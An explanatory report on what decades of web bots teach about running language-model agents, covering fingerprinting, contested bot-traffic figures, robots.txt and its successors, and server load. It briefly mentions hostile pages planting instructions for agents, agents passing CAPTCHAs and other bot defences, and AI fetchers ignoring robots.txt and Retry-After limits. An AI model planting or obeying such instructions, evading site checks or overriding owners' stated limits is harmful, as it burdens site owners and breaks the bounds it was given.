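# What decades of web bots reveal about deploying language-model agents at scale

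## Web bots, language-model agents and when a lesson carries over

A web bot is a program that acts on the web without a person directing each action. Search engines run bots that fetch pages, Wikipedia volunteers run bots that repair links, and spammers run bots that post advertisements under blog posts. Bots appeared almost as soon as the web did. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Martijn Koster published guidelines for people who write crawlers (bots that fetch pages in bulk, usually by following links) as early as 1993. In 1996, Fah-Chun Cheong published a 413-page book that he claimed listed every bot on the internet, a list that nobody could compile today.

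Language-model agents are a recent kind of program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as comparing flights and then booking one. An operator, the person or organisation that runs bots or agents, can start a thousand of them almost as easily as one. Operators of simpler bots have been doing that for thirty years. The record of that period includes overloaded servers, edit wars, spam and faked clicks, as well as the rules people tried in response. Some lessons from it apply directly to agents, but others depend on facts about older software that no longer hold, and it is difficult to tell them apart.

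### What a server records about a visitor

Fetching a web page takes several steps, and a server can record something at each. The visiting program opens a connection from an IP address, the number to which the server will send its reply. If the connection is encrypted, the program then sends an unencrypted greeting that lists the encryption methods it supports. The greeting's contents and their order vary from one piece of software to another. The program next sends its request, which names the page and includes a few descriptive lines called headers. One header, the user-agent string, is a label for the browser or bot; Google's crawler sends one containing the word "Googlebot". The server replies with HTML, the text and markup of the page. A simple bot stops there, but a browser also fetches the images that the HTML refers to and runs any JavaScript on the page, which can send back the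 screen size, fonts and plugins.

Site owners combine these traits to recognise a visitor's software, which engineers call fingerprinting. Each trait alone is weak evidence. An operator can easily change IP addresses, and can set the user-agent string to the name of another bot or an ordinary browser, which is called spoofing. Making every layer agree is harder. For example, a visitor whose header names Chrome but whose greeting matches a scripting library is probably not a person using Chrome. Site owners still can't tell from these traits who sent the program or why. A request for a product page can look the same whether it serves one shopper's assistant or a company collecting text to train a model.

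How much of this information a server gets depends on how the bot works. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, distinguish plain scrapers from automation frameworks. Plain scrapers such as cURL retrieve the HTML and cannot run JavaScript. Automation frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright drive a real browser through scripted clicks and keystrokes. Most language-model agents use such a framework, with a model deciding what to click next.

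### Kinds of bots

Tsvetkova and colleagues sort bots by what they do and by the effect their makers intend. They call bots that support or cooperate with human users benevolent, and bots that exploit users malevolent. The table gives one of their examples for each combination.

| Activity | Benevolent | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Web crawler | Bot that gathers e-mail addresses for spam |
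| Act | Wikipedia bot that removes vandalism | Click-fraud bot that inflates views of advertisements |
| Write | Wikipedia bot that edits articles | Bot farm that posts favourable app reviews |
| Imitate people | Customer service bot | Social bot that fakes grassroots support on Twitter |

The rows are easier to apply than the columns. The scheme classes high-frequency trading programs as malevolent because they make markets more volatile, which the firms running them would surely dispute. A bot built with good intentions can also harm other people. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, note that a badly written crawler could accidentally overwhelm a server by requesting too many pages at once, and that this was already a policy problem in the web's early years.

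Gorwa and Guilbeault also trace how loosely people use the word "bot". Security researchers used it for a hijacked computer under someone's remote control, other writers have used it for chat programs, and after Twitter's rise many used it for an automated account. Anyone reading a statistic about bots has to find out which of these the author counted.

Agents fit the scheme awkwardly because a single task can span all four rows. An agent asked to sell a bicycle may, within ten minutes, collect prices, fill in a form, write the advertisement and answer buyers in messages that read as if the owner had typed them. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that the security company Thales now counts AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots. For an operator, it is probably more useful to classify each action an agent may take than the agent as a whole,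 since fetching a page and posting to one burden different people.

### What a language model changes

Much of the traffic that language models generate is familiar. The companies that build them run crawlers to gather training text, and their chat services make user-triggered fetches, requesting pages to answer people's questions. An agent's visit is less familiar because nobody has written down in advance what the agent will do.

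An operator can learn how a link-repairing bot will behave by reading its code or running it on a sample of pages. A language-model agent gets an instruction in ordinary language and works out the steps as the pages come back, so the operator may not know in advance which sites it will visit, or how many. A new model version or a reworded prompt can also change the agent's behaviour even if the surrounding code stays the same, so tests of the old model and prompt are weak evidence about the new combination.

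Agents also write fluently. A filter can catch crude spam by its repeated wording, but an agent can word each of ten thousand messages differently. Agents also use ordinary browsers, sometimes on the user's own computer, in which case the site receives the same home IP address as when the user visits.

A scripted bot follows only the rules its author has coded, whereas an agent can read a site's terms of use, or a notice at the top of a wiki page, and take them into account. This could help both sides, but an agent may not act on what it reads. Drawing on earlier studies, Fayolle and colleagues report that many AI companies' crawlers follow robots.txt, the file in which a site tells bots which pages they may fetch, while agents often do not. Hostile authors can also exploit an agent's ability to read instructions by planting their own in the text of a page.

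Much of what was true of earlier web bots is still true of language-model agents, and a better model does not by itself change it. Copies are nearly free, so a small flaw in one bot becomes a large one when an operator runs thousands. Some of the burden falls on site owners, and Fayolle and colleagues list server load, hosting fees and lost advertising revenue among these burdens. Operators seldom coordinate, so well-meant Wikipedia bots undid each other's edits for years. Many of the rules, including robots.txt, bind only those who choose to follow them.

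### How much of the traffic is automated

In early June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots were making more requests for web content than people were, 57.5% against 42.5%, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Cloudflare runs a network that carries requests between websites and their visitors. More than 20% of the web uses it, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, so the company handles a very large sample of requests. On 30 September Cloudflare said that automated traffic still made up more than half of the traffic to its sites, and its report *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes agents as the fastest-growing part of that automated traffic.

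The June number covers less traffic than the headlines implied. Cloudflare's public tracker, on the page *Worldwide Overview*, defines bot traffic as a share of requests for HTML pages. When a person opens a news article, the browser makes one such request and often dozens more for images and scripts, while a plain scraper may request only the HTML. Counting HTML alone therefore tends to raise the bots' share. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, pointed out that the same tracker, set to all requests, still showed about two thirds of traffic coming from people. I think "lying" is too strong a word for the choice of denominator, but the objection is sound. It is also consistent with a figure from September 2025, when FlowingData (2025) quoted Cloudflare as saying that bots made up around 30% of global web traffic.

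It is unclear whether bot traffic first overtook human traffic in 2026. The trade site PPC Land reported from Cloudflare's annual review that people made 43.5% of HTML requests in 2025, non-AI bots 47.9%, Googlebot 4.5% and other AI bots 4.2%. Bots therefore made about 56.6% of requests, one percentage point below Prince's figure. The tracker moves by more than that within a week. Thubron, in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, found it at around 56% after a recent high of 62%. Prince called the data "a bit messy", and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that search crawlers and other standard bots had passed human traffic more than a decade before.

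Prince credited agents with the change, but the evidence for that is thinner. Weiss and colleagues found that, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for gathering AI training data, up from 22% in spring 2025. flyingpenguin found that agents were the smallest of Cloudflare's categories. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a report by the security firm Human Security, which found that agent traffic grew rapidly in 2025 but still ended the year as a tiny percentage of the total. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, which sells bot detection, measured a further 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the traffic would quadruple in a year. Agents therefore look like a small part of automated traffic that is growing very fast, and the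 growth matters more to an operator planning for next year.

None of these figures measures the number of users. In Prince's example, which Thubron repeats, a shopper visits five websites to choose a camera, while an agent doing the same task might visit 5,000. If each visit is one request, a thousand people shopping by hand make 5,000 requests, and one person with an agent makes another 5,000. Bots would then make up half the traffic even though only about one shopper in a thousand used them. The real ratio is surely less extreme (a researcher in IBM's *The web's top user?* spoke of about 20 searches for one query to a research agent), but whenever an agent makes more requests than a person would, bots' share of traffic exceeds the share of people using them. A large bot share also doesn't mean that the web is full of fake people. Gorwa and Guilbeault examined similar claims in 2018, that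 bots made more than half of all traffic, and found that those bots were mostly crawlers and scrapers, which don't communicate with people.

Published shares also differ for more ordinary reasons. Each company counts visits to its own customers' sites and decides for itself what a bot is. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* puts automated traffic at over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Akamai, another large network company, gave a figure of 42% in 2024. The 13% reported in Benjamin (2026), *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, comes from the data firm 51Degrees and covers only AI bots. Shares also vary by location. Cloudflare classes more than 90% of requests from Gibraltar as automated, which probably reflects hosting and routing rather than a large number of bot operators there. Several of these companies also sell tools for blocking or billing bots, which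 is a reason to check their definitions before relying on their headline figures.

All of the published counts are likely to be too low for agents. Detection catches traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026), so an agent using a browser that behaves like a person's can be counted as human.

### Testing whether a lesson carries over

Findings about older bots depend on circumstances that their authors did not always have reason to mention. Tsvetkova and colleagues did mention one. Wikipedia approves and monitors its bots, so they warned that results from there might not describe the malicious accounts on Twitter, which were bots of the same period. The distance to a language-model agent is greater. Four steps keep the comparison honest:

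1. Name the mechanism that produced the old result.
2. List the conditions which that mechanism needs.
3. Ask whether language-model agents, as people now run them, meet those conditions.
4. Look for direct evidence from agents, and let it overrule the reasoning where the two conflict.

An old finding is that sites can recognise bots by fingerprinting, because automated software differs from the browsers people use and leaves traces that its operator did not mean to leave. This carries over to language-model agents only if those differences persist. Most agents run on the same automation frameworks as scripted bots, so the differences should persist, though this is less certain for an agent working on its user's own desktop.

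Fayolle and colleagues tested this between January and May 2026. They set up websites with various defences, sent six language-model agents to fill in a short form on them, and recorded each visitor's connection, headers and browser traits. They could tell all six agents from people and from one another, and features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot. The lesson carries over, but the human baseline came from the researchers' own machines. People visit a busy public site with a far wider variety of browsers, some odd enough to set off false alarms.

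The result is different for the CAPTCHA, a puzzle (originally distorted text, later pictures) that a site sets to tell people from programs. It relies on the task being easy for people and hard for programs. Scripted browsers often struggle with these puzzles, but a model that can interpret images and decide what to do next narrows or closes the gap, so the third step already predicts failure. In the same experiment, some agents got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including CAPTCHAs. This was not a clean test of puzzle-solving, because some newer CAPTCHAs judge the visitor's browser and behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. The gap had also been shrinking for years, as machine learning solved the simpler puzzles and spammers paid people to solve the rest. Even so, a site owner can no longer take a solved puzzle as proof that a person is there.

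## Finding out whether an agent may read a site

An operator who wants to know whether a site's owner objects to bots normally starts with robots.txt. The format is simple and more than thirty years old, but the companies behind the largest AI services disagree about whether it applies to agents.

### From a mailing list to a standard

Martijn Koster ran a web server that bots visited regularly. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993), he asked people to reconsider whether they needed a bot. He asked those who did to name it in the user-agent string, leave an e-mail address, stay at the machine while it ran and respect sites' access barriers. He wrote that he was "ready to strangle" someone who had worked around a site's barriers to demonstrate that limiting access was difficult.

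The guidelines gave site owners no way to state their own wishes. *Important* (Koster, 1994), an e-mail to a mailing list about the web, therefore proposed a file in which they could. The file required no changes to servers, browsers or protocols, and the major robot writers already favoured the idea. Members of a separate mailing list for robot authors agreed on a text on 30 June. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (Web Robots Pages, 1994) describes the incidents that prompted the standard. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had gone into very deep trees of virtual pages, or set off scripts with side effects, such as voting. According to the same document, nobody enforces the standard or can guarantee that future robots will use it. On 3 July, Koster reported in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that most robots then running either used it already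 or would soon.

The 1994 format had lines for forbidding pages but none for allowing them, so Koster (1996), in *RFC, draft 1*, added an Allow line. In 2019 he and engineers at Google submitted a new draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It became RFC 9309 in September 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, still present the rules as requests, which "are not a form of access authorization". They also warn that listing a private directory in the file reveals its location, because anyone can read the file.

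### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose a bookshop publishes this file at the top level of its site, under the address /robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/help

User-agent: ExampleBot    # price-comparison partner
Disallow: /drafts/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The file has two groups of rules, and each begins by naming the bots it covers. The asterisk stands for any bot without a group of its own. A crawler looks for its own name first, ignoring capitalization.

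A crawler called OtherBot finds no group with its name, so it follows the first group. The line `Disallow: /search` blocks every address whose path begins with `/search`, including `/search?q=maps` and, perhaps by accident, `/searchlights`. The next line blocks everything in the members directory. The page `/members/help` matches both that line and the Allow line, but OtherBot may fetch it because the rule with the longest matching path applies. It may also fetch any page that no rule matches.

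ExampleBot follows the second group and ignores the first. It has to stay out of /drafts/, but it may fetch the search and members pages, which the shop's owner may not have intended. To keep a named bot out of those pages, the owner would have to repeat the bans in that bot's group. The text after the # is a comment. The last line is a request to wait 30 seconds between fetches, which is not part of the standard, and some crawlers ignore it.

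Koster and colleagues also specify what to do when a crawler cannot get the file. If the server returns an error in the 400 range, such as "not found", the crawler may fetch anything. If the server fails, with an error in the 500 range, the crawler must assume the owner has closed the whole site. A crawler may keep a copy of the file but should not normally use it for more than 24 hours.

This procedure doesn't suit agents well. It relies on matching a name, and an agent driving an ordinary copy of Chrome may not have one, which leaves it with the asterisk group. It is also arguable whether an agent counts as a robot. The 1994 standard concerned programs that traverse many pages by following links, while RFC 9309 refers to "automatic clients". An agent that opens one page and stops fits only the later description.

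### Why search crawlers obeyed

Many site owners welcomed robots because search engine listings brought customers, as the technical publisher O'Reilly noted. They mostly wanted to keep robots out of a few directories, and a search company lost little by skipping temporary files and endless generated pages. Obeying these limits required one small extra request. A search crawler also returned repeatedly under a name that owners recognised, so a company that annoyed them risked losing access to their pages for good.

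*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a voluntary file works when the interests of publishers and bot operators are close enough. Search companies complied, which made the remaining rule-breakers tolerable. Companies that scrape as much data as possible often ignore the file because they gain nothing by holding back.

Those conditions hold for some agents. An agent that reads a shop's page and then buys something brings the owner a customer, much as a search engine would, but an agent that summarizes ten news articles sends the publishers no readers to see their advertisements. A hobbyist whose agent visits a site once loses little if the site blocks it. An operator with thousands of agents returns to the same sites constantly, so a block would hurt it much as it would hurt a search company.

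### What bots did as the rules tightened

The largest controlled test comes from Duke University. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected the logs of 36 university websites over 40 days and found 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original file barred bots from only two pages and one directory. In the second version, they asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between requests. The third limited most bots to one section of the site, and the fourth banned them from all of it. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight crawlers, most of them from search engines.

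Kim and colleagues scored each bot from 0 to 1 on each rule. The score for the delay was the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, so a bot with gaps of 10, 40, 60 and 5 seconds would score 0.5. The score for the limit to one section was the share of requests that went to that section or to robots.txt. The score for the full ban was the share that went to robots.txt, the only file bots were still allowed to fetch.

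| Bots | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |
| AI assistants | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 |
| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

The researchers concluded from the falling averages that bots comply less as rules become stricter, but some of the fall from 0.618 to 0.261 comes from the scoring. A bot could pass the delay test by accident if it was slow for other reasons, and a visitor that made a single request got a perfect score because it had no gaps to measure. BrightEdge's crawler scored 1.000 on the delay without ever fetching robots.txt. Hardly any bot could pass the full ban by accident, since it would have to request robots.txt and nothing else.

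The same paper also compares each bot with its own behaviour under the original file, which is better evidence, and the order reverses. Of the 27 bots compared, six kept the delay significantly more often than before, while 12 moved significantly towards obeying the limit and 12 towards obeying the ban. Even the count of six overstates the delay's effect, because it includes BrightEdge.

The category averages need care too. Search engine crawlers as a group scored 0.186 under the ban, lower than any of the five that the paper lists individually. Other crawlers must have lowered the average, probably the exempted ones, which were allowed to keep reading.

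Two rows of the table matter most for agents, and each describes a single bot. The scores for AI assistants are those of ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI sends when a ChatGPT user needs a page. It already left long gaps between requests before the file included a delay, and its score fell slightly afterward. It made no detectable change when the file limited it to one section, but it obeyed the full ban perfectly. GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training data, also scored far lower on the limit (0.305) than on the ban (1.000). OpenAI's software may have handled a plain ban correctly and mishandled a ban with an exception, but that is a guess.

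The row for headless browsers covers visitors labeled HeadlessChrome, which is a Chrome browser that runs without a visible window, usually under a program's control. Many home-made agents use such a browser, but most of these visitors were probably ordinary scrapers, so the row is weak evidence about language models. It does show what to expect by default, since browsers don't check robots.txt and an agent that drives one won't either unless its developer adds that step.

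A bot can also obey an outdated copy of robots.txt. Between a quarter and a third of the bots that Kim and colleagues checked never fetched the file during a given experiment. On other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers re-read it within a week. Spoofing may also account for some apparent violations.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found better behaviour among large companies. They set up two small websites, one that banned all bots and one that banned AI crawlers by name, and waited six months. Nine AI crawlers arrived unprompted, and seven of them obeyed. Six of those seven had promised to in their documentation; the seventh was Meta's. Bytespider, from ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it, and ChatGPT-User turned up once without reading it. (An earlier version of the study, which Kim and colleagues cite, counted seven visitors,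 of which six had promised to obey and did.)

The two studies had similar results for Bytespider, which scored 0.028 under the Duke ban, but different results for Apple's Applebot, which obeyed on the two small sites and scored 0.043 at Duke. Neither study explains the difference.

Smaller operators did much worse. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 crawlers that outside developers ran for apps inside ChatGPT, by asking each app to fetch a page. One crawler obeyed robots.txt, one had a bug that made it fetch the file incorrectly, one usually skipped the file, and 20 never fetched it. Many of those developers may never have thought about robots.txt, and anyone building agents today could easily make the same omission.

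### Fetches that a user asked for

ChatGPT-User fetches pages in response to user requests, and several AI companies treat such fetches differently from crawling. OpenAI's documentation used to list ChatGPT-User among the bots that robots.txt controls, but the company dropped that commitment in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The results from Duke and from the two small sites predate the change.

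OpenAI now tells site owners that robots.txt "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because users initiate its visits, though owners can still use the file to disallow GPTBot and OpenAI's search crawler. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, but that its common crawlers always respect it when crawling automatically. Perplexity also generally ignores the file when a user asks for a page, and gives the same reason as OpenAI, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Claude.

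The argument for an exemption is that people don't check robots.txt before clicking a link, and site owners don't expect them to. An assistant that opens the page at a person's request is standing in for a reader the owner would have let in. The 1994 definition partly supports this, since a program that opens one page at someone's request isn't traversing the web.

The case against exempting agents that a person sets in motion is that software still makes the request. RFC 9309 covers automatic clients and has no exception for those started by a person. The site owner also bears the cost of the visit and may get no reader in return. TollBit (2026), which sells publishers tools for charging bots, grants that Google is open about exempting its agents, but argues that the owner is still left with a robots.txt file that does not apply to those agents.

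A lot depends on who chose the page. An assistant that summarizes a link someone pasted is doing a browser's job. But if someone asks for the best camera under $500 and the agent opens 200 pages, the agent is choosing links itself, as a crawler does, and the user has never heard of most of those pages. Google describes a fetcher as a program that typically makes a single request for a user, yet its fetchers also include Google-Agent, which agents hosted by Google use to navigate the web and carry out tasks. The exemption for fetchers rests on a user's request, so it doesn't cover a fleet that runs on a schedule with nobody waiting for an answer.

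Recent measurements of user-triggered fetches conflict. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* tested 12 assistants. The testers gave each assistant two secret web addresses, one of them disallowed by robots.txt, and asked for a summary of the page and a reference number that appeared only there. Nine assistants fetched the disallowed page. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not, although the makers of ChatGPT and Perplexity claim the right to ignore robots.txt when a user requests a page. The test was a single round on one site, so it is weak evidence.

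TollBit's data on ChatGPT-User suggest the opposite. In the first half of 2026, the bot reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). Both results are consistent with OpenAI's "may not apply", since the company could follow robots.txt in some situations and not in others.

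The 15% in that title is hard to compare with earlier figures. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and TollBit put the share at about 30% for the second half of that year. Those figures cover all kinds of AI bots, whereas the 15% covers page fetchers on European sites, so the drop from 30% isn't evidence of improvement. TollBit also counts every request for a closed page as a bypass, even if the company running the bot never promised to obey robots.txt. A bot that few site owners have heard of can have a low bypass rate simply because few sites have rules against it. For example, only 9% of European sites ban Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

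### What the proposed successors can express

A site owner who wants to use robots.txt to allow search engines but refuse AI training has to know the name of every training crawler, and even then the approach fails if a company uses one crawler for both. Google and Apple got around the second problem by inventing names that no real crawler uses. Liu and colleagues explain that an owner who bans "Google-Extended" is asking Google not to train on pages that its search crawler will still fetch.

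An IETF working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, is developing a more general version. Its August 2026 draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), describes a Content-Usage line that states which uses of the content are acceptable. An owner can put the line in robots.txt, or a server can send it along with a page. An early proposal, *Short Usage Strings for AI* (Thomson, 2025), gave the example `ai=n,search=y`, which means that search is acceptable and AI is not. The vocabulary is deliberately small. According to *AIPREF update*, shared terms mean that owners don't have to learn what every crawler is for, and the preference also covers crawlers that don't exist yet.

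A narrower signal may arrive sooner. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would honour a single robots.txt group against AI training, and an Anthropic employee, Kevin Kelley, submitted the technical draft. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*, the site owner writes `User-agent: __usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name would normally go, followed by the usual rules. Under the draft, a general ban on all bots does not count as refusing training.

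The signal does not indicate whether an agent may open a page, and the companies will apply it differently. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, in which the Gemini model bases an answer on web pages. Microsoft will stop accepting its older opt-out tags on 1 March 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives no date beyond "the coming months".

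Marro and colleagues propose that sites publish a permission manifest, agent-permissions.json, for agents that do more than read. Some of its rules apply to particular parts of a page. For example, a site owner could let agents click "Post" at most ten times an hour, or require a person's approval before an agent follows a link. The software that controls the agent's browser can check these rules before each click, so compliance doesn't depend on the model.

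Other rules are in plain English, such as one requiring the agent to add "_bot" to the username of any account it creates. These rules work only if the model interprets them correctly and follows them, and a hostile site could plant harmful instructions in the same space. The manifest can also direct agents to an API, an interface built for programs, which is usually easier for both the site and the agent than clicking through pages.

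So far the proposal has two prototypes, a library for agents and a tool that writes manifests for site owners. Marro and colleagues expect it to suit shops, booking systems and documentation better than sites that depend on advertising, where even a polite agent can cost the owner money.

Payment per crawl lets an owner set a price, which neither robots.txt nor a manifest can do. The web has had a 402 "Payment Required" status code since 1992, but hardly anyone used it. In the system Cloudflare introduced in 2025, a crawler that requests a page receives a demand for payment unless it identifies itself and agrees to pay. If it does, a broker settles the bill. The payment covers only access, so the owner would still need other rules for what the bot may do on the site.

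In July 2026 Cloudflare began to move from charging for each crawl towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer, PPC Land reports. Since 15 September it has also blocked agents and training crawlers by default from pages with advertisements on sites that newly join its network. An agent can therefore be blocked even if it obeys robots.txt.

### Before an agent opens a page

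The check belongs in ordinary code between the agent and its browser. A prompt that tells the model to respect robots.txt is not enough, since the model may forget the file or misread it. The code should do the following:

1. Look up robots.txt for the exact host before the first page, and again whenever a link or redirect leads to another host. Agents with the same operator can share one copy, which the operator should replace at least once a day.
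2. Find the group for the agent's own fixed name, or the asterisk group if there is none. An existing parser is safer than a new one. Google publishes its own, which Kim and colleagues used to validate their files.
3. Test every address against the rules, including those the model finds along the way. If the server fails to deliver the file because of an error of its own, wait.
4. Look for conditions on use, such as a Content-Usage line, a manifest or the site's terms, and store them with whatever the agent collects. A page that an agent may read for one user is not automatically available for training a model.
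5. If the answer is no, skip the page and tell the user. If the user named the page, the agent can hand back the link for the user to open. It should not try again under another name.

Often a site has no rule for an agent to follow. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey of 11,100 sites by a company that sells scraping tools, found that 24.2% had no robots.txt and another 34.1% had one with no stated position on AI. RFC 9309 allows a crawler to fetch pages from these sites, but the lack of a rule is poor evidence that the owners agree to whatever an AI company might do with those pages. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, and 75% said they would want to keep AI crawlers out if they could. Owners who object may also have said so somewhere other than robots.txt. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from a standards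 body for the news industry, lists thirteen recommended ways for a publisher to refuse data mining.

If a site has no rule on the matter, an operator can reasonably assume that an agent may do roughly what a visitor would do. The agent can open the pages its task needs, at an unhurried pace, and use them to answer the person who asked. Copying the whole site or keeping its text for training goes well beyond that, so the operator should get the site owner's permission first.

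A file is harder to interpret when it bans a list of AI bots by name, as many do, because a new agent will not be on the list. Read literally, the file allows the agent, but the names usually show what the owner was trying to stop. An owner who bans GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which both gather training data, is objecting to training, and that is little evidence of how they view an agent that reads one page for a customer. If the list includes ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, the owner has refused that kind of visit, and a new agent of the same kind should stay out. A file that bans everyone except a few search engines also excludes the agent, even if the owner wrote it long before agents existed and might welcome one now. The operator can always write to the owner and ask, as Koster recommended in 1993 to anyone whose robot would visit only a few sites.

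## Keeping the load on other people's servers low

An agent's visit uses a site's server resources even when the site allows it, and serving a page to a bot usually takes more resources than serving it to a person. Crawler developers worked out how to limit this load long before language models, but their rules mostly cover one program at a time, and an operator may run thousands of agents.

### Why bots cost more than readers

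Large sites save work by keeping copies of pages in caches. When someone opens a Wikipedia article, the nearest data centre keeps a copy for the next reader. If nobody has asked for the article in a while, the request goes to a core data centre. People tend to read the same articles, so caches handle much of their traffic. Crawlers go through everything, including pages that nobody else has opened for months, so more of their requests reach the core data centre.

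*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots made about 35% of page views on the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. They made at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, which is the requests that need a core data centre. If both percentages described the same kind of request, a bot's page view would be about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need one. Wikimedia's staff noticed the bots because most of the expensive traffic did not run JavaScript as a browser would. An agent driving a real browser does run JavaScript, so the bots' true share may be higher.

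The bandwidth that Wikimedia used for images, video and other media grew by 50% after January 2024, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models. Bots were therefore already using part of Wikimedia's spare capacity when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. Many people then watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation still described the load from automated requests as "unsustainable", according to *Add support for new global API limits* (Tweed, 2026).

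The waste is easiest to see at git.kernel.org, which publishes the source code of Linux. Anyone can copy the code's entire history with one command. Scrapers instead request a web page for each of about 1.48 million changes, then repeat this for the site's 922 near-identical copies of the code. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, reports that 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores do nothing but build these pages, more than all legitimate use requires.

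Museums, libraries and archives face similar traffic, often with much less money. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, sent a short survey to mailing lists for such institutions in April 2025 and followed it with 17 interviews. Of 43 respondents, 39 had seen traffic rise. Twenty-seven of those attributed the rise at least partly to bots, and seven more thought bots might be involved. At one site the processor load rose from under 25% to 100% within minutes, and it returned to 100% as soon as staff restarted the server. Another site normally had about 500 visits a day but got around 10,000 roughly once a month.

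The survey is good evidence of what a swarm of bots does to a small site, but weak evidence of how many sites have the problem. Institutions with bot trouble had more reason to answer, as Weinberg acknowledges, and the survey's title said it was about AI-related bots, though some respondents had bots and no trouble. Respondents were also often guessing at the cause, since few had counted bots before their sites failed.

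The newer evidence comes from individual sites and news reports. *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026) says the American Library Association was receiving reports of automated searches flooding catalogues. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) describes academic library sites slowing down or crashing. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a database of philanthropic donors counted 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person.

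Site owners blame most of this on crawlers that gather training data. An agent that opens a popular page for one user probably puts little more load on the site than the user would. Searches can add more load because each query or combination of filters produces its own page, which a cache is unlikely to hold. The library of the University of North Carolina normally had about 15 searches a month containing "Finnish" and "music", but it had 11,329 on one day in December 2024. Agents that compare products or look up records often use search boxes, so they can put a heavy load on a site even at modest volumes.

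### Pacing one agent

The first rule is to leave time between requests, so that one visitor doesn't take up a server's whole capacity. Under Wikimedia Foundation's *Robot policy*, bots reading its websites should keep fewer than 10 requests open at once and average under 20 a second. For smaller services such as its bug tracker, the limit is one request at a time with a second between them. Some requests also take more work to answer than others, so a bot using Wikimedia's main programming interface should wait five seconds after any request that took more than one second. Most small sites publish no such numbers. A reasonable starting pace for an agent on an unfamiliar site is one request every six to eight seconds, which is how long Weinberg's respondents said people look at an object before moving on.

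A server can also send a "slow down" reply. Status code 429 means the visitor has made too many requests, and 503 usually means the server is overloaded. Either can come with a Retry-After header giving the number of seconds to wait. Waiting that long gives the server time to recover and makes the visitor less likely to be blocked.

None of the large AI services tested in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) waited as long as the Retry-After header specified. The researchers set up their own web servers, planted unique codes in the pages and asked the services questions about those pages, so that they could match each request in the server's log to a question. The table shows how many requests one question caused when something went wrong; the last row counts the redirects that each service followed.

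| What the server returned | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Page forbidden or missing | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirects | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

xAI's numbers are not all retries, because its service typically sends about six requests for a question even when the page loads normally. The OpenAI result is the more ordinary mistake. Retrying after a temporary error is allowed, but if every visitor repeats a failed request several times without waiting, a server gets the most traffic just when it can handle the least.

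Exponential backoff prevents an agent's retries from overloading a server. The agent waits one second after the first failure, two after the second, then four and eight, up to a fixed maximum, and gives up after several attempts. It should not retry if the page is missing or forbidden.

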